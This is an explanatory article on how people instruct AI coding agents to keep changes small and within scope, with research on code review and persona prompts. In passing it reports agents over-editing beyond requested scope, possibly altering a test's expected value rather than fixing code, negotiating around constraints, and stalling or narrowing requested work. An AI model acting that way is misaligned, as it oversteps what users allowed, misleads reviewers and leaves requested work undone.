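# Asking AI coding agents to follow the habits of experienced engineers

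## Pull requests, scope and how coding agents are instructed

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code repository (the files of a software project, with their history), edits those files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. Well-known examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agents in the Cursor editor. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code says that the user describes what they want and the agent works out how to build it. Many users also tell the agent how to work, often by asking it to follow the habits of experienced engineers, who keep each change small, stay within the task and leave other work for a later change. These habits developed around the pull request, the usual way of getting a change into a shared project.

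### From task to merge

Work on a shared project usually starts with an issue, a written bug report or request. A developer creates a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and saves edits there in steps called commits. The diff is the set of lines that the change adds and removes. When the developer thinks the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others review before it enters the project. Automated checks run the project's tests on the branch. Reviewers read the diff, ask questions, and either request corrections or approve the change. Someone with the necessary permission then merges the branch into the project, and everyone else's later work builds on the change.

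An agent can do nearly all of this up to the review, including writing the pull request description, so a person may first see the work as a finished diff. Tests show whether the code gives the right result in the cases somebody thought to test. Most experiments on agents measure the resolve rate, which is the share of benchmark tasks for which the agent's change passes the task's tests. The resolve rate doesn't measure reviewability, which is how quickly and accurately a person can understand a change and judge whether to accept it. A 900-line diff may pass every test and still take an afternoon to read. A change that is easy to read isn't necessarily correct either, even if it is only four lines long and takes a minute to read.

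Developers commonly divide work by deferral, which means deliberately leaving some of it for a later, follow-up pull request. For example, a reviewer might point out a confusing function name, and the author might agree to change it next week. Until somebody opens the follow-up, it exists only as a promise or an entry in a list of issues.

Stacked pull requests are a series of small pull requests, each building on the one before and reviewed separately. The first might add a database column, the second the code that fills it, and the third the page that displays it. Each branch starts from the previous one, so the reviewer of the second pull request sees only the lines it changes. The drawback is that if a reviewer asks for a correction in the first, the author has to carry it through the rest. A stack divides work that the task requires, whereas a follow-up usually contains work that can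 wait.

In *Anti-patterns*, a guide to working with agents, the programmer Simon Willison applies the same customs to agent-written code. Willison wants pull requests small enough to review efficiently, prefers several small ones to one big one, and notes that an agent can easily split the work. He also says the sender should read the code and the agent's description of it before asking anyone else to, and should include evidence of this, such as notes on manual testing.

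### The date parser

Suppose a user of a billing program reports that it rejects 29 February as a date, and a developer asks an agent to fix the date parser. The fix takes four lines in one file and a new test in another. While working on it, the agent finds that the reporting code contains a near copy of one of the parser's helper functions, and that five more files call that copy. A test of invoice emails also fails, as it did before the agent changed anything. The agent could respond in at least four ways that seem reasonable.

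| Response | Diff of the parser pull request | The other two problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fix everything in one pull request | Nine files | Both disappear, if the fixes are right |
| Fix the parser and say nothing | Two files | The developer does not hear of them from the agent |
| Fix the parser and report the rest | Two files | The developer reads about them and decides |
| Fix the parser and open follow-up pull requests | Two files | Two more pull requests wait for review |

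With the nine-file version, the reviewer has to check whether the two helpers behaved alike, since one might accept "Sept" as a month and the other not. The reviewer also has to check whether the agent repaired the invoice code or only changed the total that the test expects. If the reports break after the merge, the quickest remedy is to revert the pull request, which also removes the leap-year fix. On the other hand, the developer gets all the work at once, and nobody has to remember to do any of it later.

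If the agent reports nothing, the diff stays small but nobody learns what the agent found. Review can also become harder, because the reviewer sees a failing test and cannot tell whether the parser change caused it. The agent can clear this up in a two-sentence report with very little effort, though somebody still has to act on it. Follow-up pull requests save that person the work of writing the fixes, but they also add two changes that nobody requested to other people's review queue.

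Scope means the changes a task calls for, in the view of the person who assigned it. Changing more code than the task needs is over-editing, even if the result works. The scope looks obvious in the example, but small differences in the project would change it, even if the request were worded the same way. If the copied helper contains the same leap-year bug, a developer who asked for correct dates probably wants the reports corrected too. If the project blocks merging while any test fails, an agent that ignores the invoice test delivers a fix that nobody can merge.

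### Roles, limits and procedures

Instructions to "work like a good engineer" come in three kinds, which have different effects on the date parser.

A persona prompt gives the model a role, such as "You are a senior engineer." This example doesn't mention any files or forbid anything, so the agent has to infer what a senior engineer would do about the duplicated helper. Senior engineers disagree about that, since some tidy code whenever they come across it, while others would reject a colleague's tidying in review.

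A limit is an instruction not to make certain changes. For example, "Do not refactor unrelated code" (to refactor is to reorganise code without changing what it does) rules out merging the two helpers in the parser pull request. The agent may still report the duplicate, but it doesn't have to. Anyone can check the diff to see whether the agent followed a limit, though people may disagree about what counts as unrelated.

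A procedure, such as "write the test first", prescribes steps or their order but does not limit the size of the change. The finished diff does not show whether the agent complied, because a test looks the same whether it was written first or last. To check, a reviewer would need the log of the agent's commands or the order of its commits.

Everyday instructions mix limits, procedures and roles. "Keep pull requests small and put the rest in a follow-up" combines a limit on the current change with a procedure for the remaining work. "You are a senior engineer who never touches unrelated code" combines a role with a limit, so if the diffs shrink, the limit alone may be the reason.

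### Where an instruction sits

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, standing instructions and a place to work. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents obey operational rules, distinguishes six places where an agent receives instructions, with different people writing in each.

| Place | Usual writer | Possible content in the date-parser case |
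|---|---|---|
| Harness default | The company that makes the agent product | Run the tests before stopping |
| System prompt | The developer who configures the model | "You are a senior engineer" |
| Tool description | The author of the tool | How to edit a few lines without rewriting the file |
| Skill file | Whoever wrote down the method for reuse | "Write the test first" |
| Rule file | The project's maintainers | "Do not refactor unrelated code" |
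| User request | The person with the task | "Fix the leap-year bug, and change only the parser and its test" |

A rule file is a text file of standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of work, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Harness-IF* calls it a project file. *GPT 5.1 prompt*, a third-party copy of the instructions for OpenAI's Codex agent, describes AGENTS.md files as a way for humans to give the model "instructions or tips", such as coding conventions or how to run the tests. A skill file covers one kind of work and includes a description of when the agent should use it.

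The pairings in the table are typical, but many instructions could go in several places. Huang and colleagues give the example of a branch-naming rule, which fits in a rule file or a system prompt but makes no sense in a tool description. Placement can matter when instructions conflict. In their pilot with four conflicts and nine model builds, models generally prioritized system prompts, rule files and user requests over tool and skill descriptions. If a team keeps "write the test first" in a skill, an agent may therefore follow a contrary line in AGENTS.md instead.

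### What Anthropic publishes on scope

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training them. It asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Its coding example is close to the date parser. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed presumably cares about the whole program, and so wants Claude to mention any other bugs it finds, "but not necessarily fix" them. That favours fixing the parser and reporting the other bugs. Claude may object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then attempt it that way. The document describes what Anthropic is aiming for, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

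Anthropic's prompting guides for developers are more practical, and they show how often its models have needed extra instructions to stay within scope. *Prompting best practices* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. Its sample prompt to prevent this includes the line "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding code cleaned up." *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the later model can add steps or substitute its own view of what the task should be. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* supplies another instruction, to limit the tidying and refactoring that model may do at higher effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks.

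Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the closest match to the date parser example. When a developer asks the model for an open-ended feature, it sometimes also fixes nearby code, extends behaviour that the task did not mention, or commits more test files than the change warrants. Anthropic suggests telling it to leave pre-existing bugs and performance concerns alone "unless the requested behavior cannot work without it", and to report them as follow-ups in its summary. The exception covers the case where the parser cannot work until the agent repairs something else. It is less clear whether it covers a project that blocks merging on a failing test, because the parser itself works.

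Anthropic says this instruction substantially reduces unrequested additions and committed test code "with no measurable change in task success". The claim is useful, and Anthropic is the company best placed to test it, but it gives no figures and does not describe the tasks. Task success also doesn't show whether a diff is easy to review. Fewer unrequested lines probably help, but the guide doesn't measure that.

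The same guide also addresses the opposite fault. Fable 5.1 sometimes describes the next step and stops, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. In a second sample instruction, Anthropic tells the agent to treat the request as the scope and not to "quietly narrow, widen, or swap it". The agent may suggest cleanup outside the task at the end, but it must do all the requested work unless the user decides to reduce it. For example, it may leave the duplicated helper for later, but it may not fix half of the leap-year bug and list the rest as future work.

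Roles play little part in this advice. According to Anthropic's general guide, a role in the system prompt focuses the model's behaviour and tone, and "even a single sentence makes a difference". The guide's example is an assistant that specialises in Python, with no claim about scope. Nearly all the instructions on scope set limits, though they occasionally compare the agent to a person, such as by asking it to read ambiguity as "a careful colleague" would.

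Anthropic has become more sceptical of prescribed procedures as its models have improved. For Opus 5, it advises developers to remove verification steps they wrote for older models, because the model checks its own work anyway and the extra instructions waste tokens. In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic warns that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower the quality of the output, though it still recommends an explicit checking routine for long runs. In July, Willison (2026) passed on the similar advice that letting Fable judge when to write tests works better than giving it a rule such as testing only the larger features. Anthropic's constitution gives the general argument for fewer instructions, comparing the model to senior professionals, who are trusted to use judgment rather than follow rigid checklists.

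Limits may also do harm. In notes from a talk with the Claude Code team, Willison recorded that lists of "don't do X and don't do Y" can reduce the quality of the latest models' results, and that the team had recently cut its system prompt by 80%. But several of Anthropic's own samples are strings of sentences beginning with "don't". This observation and the samples are consistent if one short limit does no harm but a long list of them does, though neither source tests this.

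### What OpenAI publishes on scope

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, lists misreading the user's intent and making mistakes in execution as two sources of harm. The assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It can limit the damage from mistakes by controlling side effects and "staying within bounds", among other ways. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent has to fill in details the user left out, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. An unrequested edit to the reporting code is a mild side effect, but the principle does not cover whether the agent should mention the duplicated helper.

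OpenAI's current developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, leaves more of the decision to the user. It recommends describing a codebase's conventions and specifying "how narrowly to scope a change". In its sample prompts, OpenAI mainly pushes the agent to complete the task, telling it to have a bias towards action and take next steps "within task scope", but to stop and ask if the scope would change significantly. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI likewise told developers to specify test expectations, acceptance criteria, and when the agent should continue or ask for help.

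In its GPT-6.2 guide, OpenAI suggests that the agent reuse existing functions where it can. With the date parser, this might lead the agent to merge the duplicated helpers, but OpenAI also tells it to preserve whatever behaviour the callers rely on. The guide also says the agent should skip new tests unless the user requests them, the repository requires them, or existing tests would miss a specific regression (something that worked until a change broke it). A test for 29 February plausibly qualifies, but extra tests for every other date format would be harder to justify.

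Neither company's guidance clearly endorses the fourth response, in which the agent opens follow-up pull requests on its own initiative. In Anthropic's Fable 5.1 guide, a "follow-up" is an item in the agent's closing summary. A sample instruction in Anthropic's general guide, aimed at Opus 4.6, requires the user's confirmation before the agent pushes code, because other people can see the result. OpenAI lets the agent create draft pull requests without asking, but as a way to finish what the user requested.

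### The product's own default

A user's instruction competes with the instructions already in the agent's harness. In a thread on Cursor's support forum, *Linear @Cursor cloud agent (Sonnet 4.5) makes overly broad edits*, a user complained that an agent had edited about 18 files for a task that should have needed changes to one or two. The user had started the agent from Linear, an issue tracker, and it ran on Cursor's servers. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent inside Cursor's editor kept closer to the request.

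A member of Cursor's staff replied that the difference was "expected behavior". Cursor sets up its cloud agents to finish a task with nobody available to answer questions. The agents run the tests and style checks, get the branch into a working state and commit the result. Because they "optimize for completeness", they are more likely to fix unrelated errors and to clean up or reformat nearby code. The editor's agent works interactively and tends to be more careful on small tasks. The evidence is one complaint and one explanation, with no controlled comparison, and Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. Still, both products used the same model, and the staff member knew how Cursor had configured them.

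The date parser example shows how such a default widens a change. An agent told to leave the branch in a working state has a reason to repair the invoice test, because that test fails on the branch. The developer, who asked only for a parser fix, may never see the instruction that led to the extra edits.

A Cursor staff member acknowledged that the cloud agent can be "over-eager on small tasks" and suggested that users name the file it may change in the task prompt and forbid unrelated fixes and reformatting. To apply such limits to every task, users can put them in a rule file that only Cursor's cloud agents read, or in AGENTS.md, which applies both in the cloud and in the editor. The staff member recommended the editor's agent for very small edits.

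## Why engineers keep changes small, and whether the reasons apply to agents

Limits such as "change only the parser" are older than coding agents. The rules for stable versions of the Linux kernel cap a patch at 100 lines. Google's engineering guide treats 100 lines as a reasonable size and 1,000 as too large, and Microsoft recommends small, incremental changes because they are easier to understand. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) gathered these guidelines and found most of them vague. In an interview study it cites, one developer said a change must be at most 250 lines long for anyone to review it properly.

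The advice to keep changes small usually means that each change should be short and have a single purpose, but a change can meet one standard and fail the other. Renaming a function across 200 files has a single purpose but produces a large diff. A 12-line diff can fix a bug and also change an unrelated default setting.

### The reasons behind the norm

The most common reason for keeping changes small is that reviewers have limited attention. The nine-file version of the date-parser change would spread that attention over three separate problems. Salesforce, a business-software company, says that even before AI, reviewers often gave oversized changes only a superficial review.

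Small changes are also easier to undo, because reverting one doesn't remove unrelated fixes along with the fault.

The third reason is that small changes make it easier to find the cause of a bug. The bisect command in Git, a version-control program, looks for the change that introduced the bug. It picks the version halfway between a good one and a bad one, the developer (or a script) tests that version, and the search continues in the half that must contain the bug. About ten tests are enough to search 1,000 changes. But bisect only identifies the change, and somebody still has to find the bug inside it, which is much quicker when the change is four lines long than when it is 900.

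Merge conflicts happen when two people edit the same lines on different branches. A branch that touches many files and stays open for a week is more likely to cause one than a two-file branch that merges the same morning.

Finally, small changes make responsibility clearer. If a pull request contains only one decision, the project's history shows who made it and who approved it. A reviewer who approved a nine-file change to get the leap-year fix may also have approved a new invoice total without noticing it.

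### Splitting a change for review

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested the argument about attention directly. They recruited 28 volunteers, of whom 12 were professional developers and the rest master's or doctoral students. Each volunteer first added three features to a small open-source Java game, to get to know its code. They then reviewed two changes to it. One gave an enemy character its behaviour, and the other refactored a method that all the enemies used. Together the changes came to about 100 lines in seven files, and the researchers had planted three bugs in them.

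Half the volunteers received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two. Everyone had the same code to read, so the experiment measured the effect of separating the changes by purpose rather than the effect of reading less code.

| Outcome | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
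| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Splitting the change reduced false alarms, such as a reviewer's complaint that only one class used a method when several did, but it did not help reviewers find more bugs or finish sooner. Screen recordings showed that reviewers with separate pull requests opened more of the related files before commenting, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms.

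The result on false alarms is fairly fragile. It rests on seven comments, and the researchers chose not to correct for testing several outcomes. With a standard correction for the four outcomes in the table, a p-value of 0.03 would no longer be significant. Groups of 14 are also too small to rule out a moderate increase or decrease in bugs found.

Reviewers in the two groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, but those with separate pull requests rated the changes as better structured, and some with the mixed pull request asked the author to split it. A team that relied on its reviewers' opinions would therefore think splitting helps more than this experiment could show. Di Biase and colleagues still recommend splitting changes, because it had some benefits and did not measurably lengthen the review. They add that the benefit could be greater for larger changes, or for maintainers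 who review many changes a day.

Other experiments are more favourable to smaller or separated changes. Tao and Kim (2015) found that students completed review tasks better when changes were separated, in about the same time. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones. The findings therefore conflict on whether reviewers catch more when a change is smaller or cleaner, but they consistently show that splitting a given piece of work saves little or no reading time.

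Mixed changes can also distort a project's history. Herzig and Zeller (2013) studied these "tangled" changes, and di Biase and colleagues cite later work by the same researchers on the noise such changes add to analyses of past bugs. If a developer commits all nine files under the label "fix leap-year bug", then long after the review, someone else who runs a program to count bug fixes per file will find nine faulty files when there was only one.

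### Size and waiting time

Engineers at Google keep most changes small. According to Kudrjavets and colleagues, Sadowski and others (2018) found in data from 9 million code reviews that the median change there modified 24 lines, and that over 10% of changes modified a single line. These figures don't show whether keeping changes small helps, or how much the guidelines influence their size. Kudrjavets and colleagues point out that changes in their own data may be small because engineers follow the advice or because most maintenance work consists of small fixes.

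Kudrjavets and colleagues tested the common belief that small pull requests merge sooner. They analysed 826,259 merged pull requests from ten popular GitHub projects in each of ten programming languages. The median size was 22 lines, and 90% had 381 lines or fewer. The rank correlation between size and time to merge was 0.26 overall, ranging from 0.20 for TypeScript to 0.37 for Python. A correlation of 1 would mean that larger pull requests always took longer, and 0 would mean there was no such tendency. Another 401,790 reviews from eight projects on other platforms gave correlations between 0.13 and 0.30.

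Larger pull requests tended to wait longer to be merged (a correlation of 0.26), but size explains only about 7% of the variation in rank. The study's conclusion that size has no relationship with time to merge is therefore a little too strong. Projects owned by companies had larger pull requests than other projects (a median of 43 lines against 20) and still merged them faster, in about 14 hours against 17.

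Most earlier studies had found a larger effect of size. Kononenko and colleagues (2018) studied 1,475 pull requests in one project owned by Shopify and found that size significantly affected review time. In the Linux kernel, Jiang, Adams and German (2013) found that larger patches took longer to review but not longer to integrate. The difference between those two measures could reconcile some of the results, because reading is only part of the wait, and a 20-line change can sit unopened for a day. But Kudrjavets and colleagues also had approval times for their eight extra projects, and size correlated only weakly with those too.

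This evidence doesn't settle what happens when a developer splits a particular change. The GitHub data compare different pieces of work and include only those that eventually merged. A developer who cuts one change into five dependent pieces might get five quick reviews or wait for a reviewer five times.

### Two companies where agents write most of the code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product with no hand-written code. In five months, its Codex agents produced about a million lines and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven did later. Human review is optional. The agent reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they approve.

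Few checks can block a merge in this project. When a test fails intermittently, the team often lets the work continue and deals with the test in a later run. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce code much faster than people can look at it, waiting loses more time than correcting mistakes later. He says the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project.

OpenAI's pull requests are short-lived, but we can't tell from that how big they are. Based on the totals, they average nearly 700 lines. Changes by the human developers that Kudrjavets and colleagues studied also had a high mean, 584 lines, but only because a few were gigantic. The median was 22 lines. Most of OpenAI's pull requests could be small as well.

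The team uses small changes for maintenance. Its engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor agent code. Now background agents look for code that departs from a set of written principles and open a targeted refactoring pull request for each problem. Most of these pull requests can be reviewed in under a minute and are merged automatically. One principle is to prefer shared utility code to separate helper functions, so a duplicated date helper would probably get its own pull request.

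When a third engineer joined Lopopolo's team, the agents began producing more code than the team could review, according to a podcast summary from Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The team had to trust the code partly for this reason, and had not first found that human review was unnecessary. Hundreds of people at OpenAI have used the product, which shows that the method can work, but Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how coherent the design of such a system will remain over years.

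Anthropic went through a similar change. In March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests were being skimmed rather than read carefully. In an engineering post on redesigning its source control, Anthropic (2026) said that it had merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 in September. It now considers systems built for human scale, such as source control and automated checks, to be the bottleneck. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which peaks at 30,401 merges in a day. The chart counts merges, not lines, so it doesn't show whether the typical change grew or shrank.

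According to a summary of his posts in Claude Code Best Practice's *Squash Merging & PR Size Distribution* (2026), Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, merged 141 pull requests on one day in March, with a median size of 118 lines. That is five times Google's median but close to the size Google's guide calls reasonable. The figures cover a single day's work by one very productive person.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's history. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks security. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code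 always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents.

### Limited attention

Reviewers' limited attention is a stronger reason to keep changes small when an agent writes the code and a person reviews it. *What's the Purpose of PRs in the Age of AI?* (Bennison, 2026) describes developers who used to open one or two pull requests every two weeks and now open five or ten, often longer ones, for reviewers who read no faster. *Small Batches Still Matter When Agents Write The Code*, by Marko Anastasov, mentions a team that tries to cap pull requests at 500 lines and keeps failing. Over 90% of the pull requests in Kudrjavets and colleagues' GitHub data would have met that cap. Anastasov attributes the team's difficulty to agents never getting tired and carrying on until the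 feature looks complete.

Anastasov recommends dividing large work into pieces that a team can review and release separately. The agent keeps a plan in a text file, and a fresh agent session handles each piece, reading the plan at the start and updating it at the end. This should keep each diff manageable, but it won't help a team whose main problem is too many lines for too few reviewers. Ten pull requests of 100 lines still contain 1,000 lines to read, and di Biase and colleagues found no saving in review time from splitting.

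In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) proposes that reviewers read less instead. Bakker thinks a pull request's author should check the code with an agent before opening it, then ask colleagues only about decisions that matter, such as the name of a new public interface or the risk in changing a default. If there are no such decisions, the author should say so, and the team can merge the change without further review if it has enough trust and good enough automated checks. For the date parser, the author might ask whether the reports should also accept 29 February, without asking anyone to read the four-line fix.

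Bakker's approach would save a good deal of attention, but it depends on the author knowing which decisions matter. An author who doesn't notice that an agent changed an invoice total can't ask about it. A small diff makes this oversight less likely, so the approach still benefits from narrow changes even though fewer people read them. Bakker also suggests tools that detect changes to public interfaces, which would catch some of the cases that authors miss.

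When another agent reviews the change, the limits of human attention no longer apply directly. An account from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes Anthropic's review agents following code across several files. One agent, reviewing an encryption refactor, found a fault in adjacent code that the refactor had not caused. For most pull requests at Anthropic, the human reviewer now skims for design problems and assumes that the agents have checked whether the code works.

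The agents may still do better with small diffs, but there is little evidence either way. Anthropic has reported that its review agents found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50. Large changes have more places for bugs, so these figures don't show whether the agents missed a larger share of the bugs in them. To test this properly, researchers could plant the same faults in whole and split versions of a change, as di Biase and colleagues did, and give both to agents.

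Agent reviewers can also widen a change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic calls adversarial review, in which a model tries to find flaws in the work, "incredibly effective" but sometimes myopic. Engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to address hypothetical concerns. A team that tells its coding agent to stay within scope may need to tell the reviewing agent the same thing, or the reviewer will request the edits that the coding agent avoided.

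Small diffs also don't help a reviewer who has the same blind spot as the author. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) criticises Anthropic's process because every agent in it is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The logs cover one developer's projects, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

If no person reads the code, the diff no longer has to suit a human reader. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, recommends leaving code unread for everything except truly critical systems, and has agents collect evidence that the code works while a supervising model checks it. Better tests make this approach more plausible. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends several kinds, including differential tests, which run two versions of some code on the same inputs and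 compare the results. Such a test could show more reliably than a person reading nine files whether the two date helpers both accept "Sept", but it could not show whether they should.

Anastasov objects that people have to understand the systems they are responsible for, whoever writes the code. A reviewer who reads only for bugs may be replaceable, but reviewers also learn how the system works. Wang agrees that review also builds shared knowledge. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team answers that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was surely true of many large systems before agents, but each part usually had at least one person who had written it or read it closely.

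Bennison thinks a company that gives up its employees' knowledge of the code will from then on need AI to understand it, at a cost that grows with the codebase. A company that wants to keep that knowledge must accept slower reviews. Neither choice is obviously wrong. A team that can ask an agent to explain any function has less need to remember it, but may also be less able to tell when the explanation is wrong.

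### Undoing a change and finding a fault

Anastasov's other main reason for small batches is quick rollback. This reason depends much less on who writes or reads the code, because nobody has to understand a faulty change to revert it. Being able to undo a change also becomes more valuable if fewer people check it before the merge. Wang says that the Claude Code team moved most of the reading to machines and "invested heavily in making it fast and easy to undo mistakes".

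The team can also undo a change without reverting its pull request. It places new features behind flags, which are switches that turn a feature off without removing its code, and tries the features inside Anthropic before a gradual public release. With a flag, a 2,000-line feature can be as quick to withdraw as a 20-line one. Flags work less well for edits to shared code. If an agent merges the two date helpers as part of a new feature, switching off the feature will probably leave the merged helper in place.

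OpenAI's team relies more on quick corrections. If the nine-file change breaks the reports, an agent might repair them within minutes and keep the leap-year fix, so the size of the original diff matters less. But users are left with broken reports until then, and the repair may contain another mistake. Fixing the code also doesn't correct invoices that have already gone out with the wrong total.

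Anthropic has some encouraging data on reverts. From June to September, merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would still have been 20% more reverts. Anthropic also released new models during those months, so the figures can't isolate the effect of small changes or of the review process. And the team can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, which may take longer than a few months.

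Searching for the change that caused a bug also remains useful when agents write all the code. Each test in a bisect search halves the number of commits left to check, so searching a day with 30,000 merges takes only about 15 tests. Cherny combines each pull request into a single commit partly to help with this kind of search. An agent can run the search itself and then read a 900-line change quickly, so a large diff slows the last step less than it used to. A small diff still leaves the agent fewer possible causes to consider and makes its answer easier for a person to check.

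### Merge conflicts

Agents make conflicts easier to resolve, but they also create more opportunities for them. At 30,000 merges a day, an average of 1,250 changes land every hour, though most will be in unrelated files. Lopopolo says that a Codex run often lasts more than six hours, which is long enough for the surrounding code to change several times in a busy project.

An agent can easily combine two sets of edits to the same lines, but problems that produce no conflict warning are harder. Suppose one agent removes the copied date helper while another adds a report that calls it. The edits are in different files, so they merge cleanly, but the report then fails. The Claude Code team guards against this with a merge queue, which applies each change to the latest version of the code and reruns the checks before merging. This catches the broken report if a test covers it, regardless of the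 diff's size or whether a person has read it.

Small changes are still useful with the queue. A two-file change is less likely to conflict with other work, and the agent has less to redo if the checks fail. This reason holds fairly well whether people review the code, agents review it, or neither reviews it before the merge. But changes can be too small, because every extra pull request means another run of the checks.

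### Responsibility

Bakker and Anastasov disagree less than they appear to, mainly about whether a second person has to understand a change before it merges. Bakker would let many changes merge without a second reader, but insists that the developer who opens a pull request is responsible for it, however much of it an agent wrote. That developer need not know every line, but does need to know which public interfaces changed, how the program's behaviour will differ, and what might go wrong. Anastasov wants each piece of work to be small enough for one person to understand as a whole.

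Bakker's minimum requirement for a pull request without review is a single sentence saying what changed and why. That sentence is easy to write for the four-line parser fix but hard to write honestly for the nine-file version, so the rule favours single-purpose changes even though it sets no limit on lines.

It is harder to say who is responsible for a change when an agent opens, reviews and merges it. On Lopopolo's team, agents often merge their own pull requests, while people choose the work, define what counts as acceptable and check the outcomes. Those people are responsible for the product as a manager is, even when it breaks because of an edit none of them approved. Small changes still leave a clearer record of what the agent did and which request it was working on, but that record can't show that a person accepted the risk, because nobody was asked to approve the merge.

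## Experiments on telling an agent it is a senior engineer

The shortest way to ask for an experienced engineer's habits is to tell the model that it is an experienced engineer. In a January 2026 blog post, *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer Edward Yang (ezyang) argued that such a prompt leaves out most of what a senior engineer contributes.

Yang's example is a request for a command-line calculator, worded the same way whatever the user needs it for. An agent that added automated tests, crash reports and telemetry (code that reports how people use the program) would look ridiculous if the user wanted a short script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the user planned to release the calculator. Telemetry could make sense in a company's internal tool but would be badly out of place in an open-source calculator that runs only on its owner's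 machine.

In Yang's account, a senior engineer knows the project's circumstances well enough to tell these cases apart, and does necessary work that nobody asked for. A helpful assistant's first obligation is to follow instructions. On this view, "You are a senior engineer" is a poor way to keep an agent within scope. In the date-parser example, an engineer might insist on fixing the copied helper the same day if they knew that the reports go to the tax office, but would leave it alone if they knew that the team was about to replace the reporting code. An agent given only the job title doesn't know which situation it is in.

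Yang also imagines a very senior engineer on the first day of a large project. They would read code and documents, talk to colleagues, watch how the on-call staff handle failures and take a few small starter tasks rather than start coding right away. An agent could get the same knowledge in three ways, none of them easy. The user could write it all down, but would have to do so again for every project. The user could tell the agent how to find it, though some of it exists only in people's heads. Or the model could keep learning on the job, but only as fast as the job provides experience. Yang adds that even a capable agent might never work this way, because users don't expect a coding tool to ask about partner teams.

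Anthropic's advice has moved in a similar direction. In late 2025, Anthropic called role prompting the most powerful use of a system prompt and listed "enhanced accuracy" among its benefits. In its current guide, Anthropic omits the claim about accuracy from its advice on roles and asks developers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know their norms. One example in the older guide compares a plain request to analyse some accounts with a request addressed to the chief financial officer of a software company. The second answer is much better, but the second prompt also mentions a board meeting, investors who want fast growth, and their worry about how quickly the company spends its cash, and these details may have helped more than the title did.

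Andreas Påhlsson-Notini's *Less human AI agents, please* (April 2026) objects to the imitation itself. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) complains that agents already show their human origin through "lack of stringency, lack of patience, lack of focus". They drift from awkward tasks towards familiar ones and respond to hard constraints by "negotiating with reality". An agent told to edit only the date parser might also edit the reports and explain, as a confident colleague might, that the fix was incomplete without them.

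This is an impression, not a measurement, and an agent could break a constraint for reasons unrelated to imitating people. Yang and Påhlsson-Notini also want different things from an agent, since one that never went beyond its instructions would leave the public calculator without tests. But both give a reason to doubt that assigning an agent a human role will give it only the traits the user had in mind.

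### Two engineers and a librarian

In July, Salomon, Israel and colleagues at Bluebear Security tested personas in a controlled experiment (*The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, 2026). They preregistered it, fixing their hypotheses and rules of analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

The researchers wrote biographies of three people, each several paragraphs long. Maya has spent about seven years on long-lived server systems, splits up large functions and prefers explicit interfaces. Ron has spent about six years at small startups and distrusts abstraction. Linnea is a research librarian, and her biography contains nothing about code. They included her to check whether any long biography would change the results. None of the biographies includes instructions on how to program. The researchers used a neutral system prompt as the comparison.

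The 12 tasks were split equally among refactoring a tangled module, fixing a bug and writing new code to a specification. Half were in Python and half in TypeScript. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each answered every task five times under every system prompt, giving 480 replies. An automated test suite checked the code. Correctness here means the average share of tests passed, so a reply that fails one test in ten still scores 0.9, though it would be a failure under a resolve rate.

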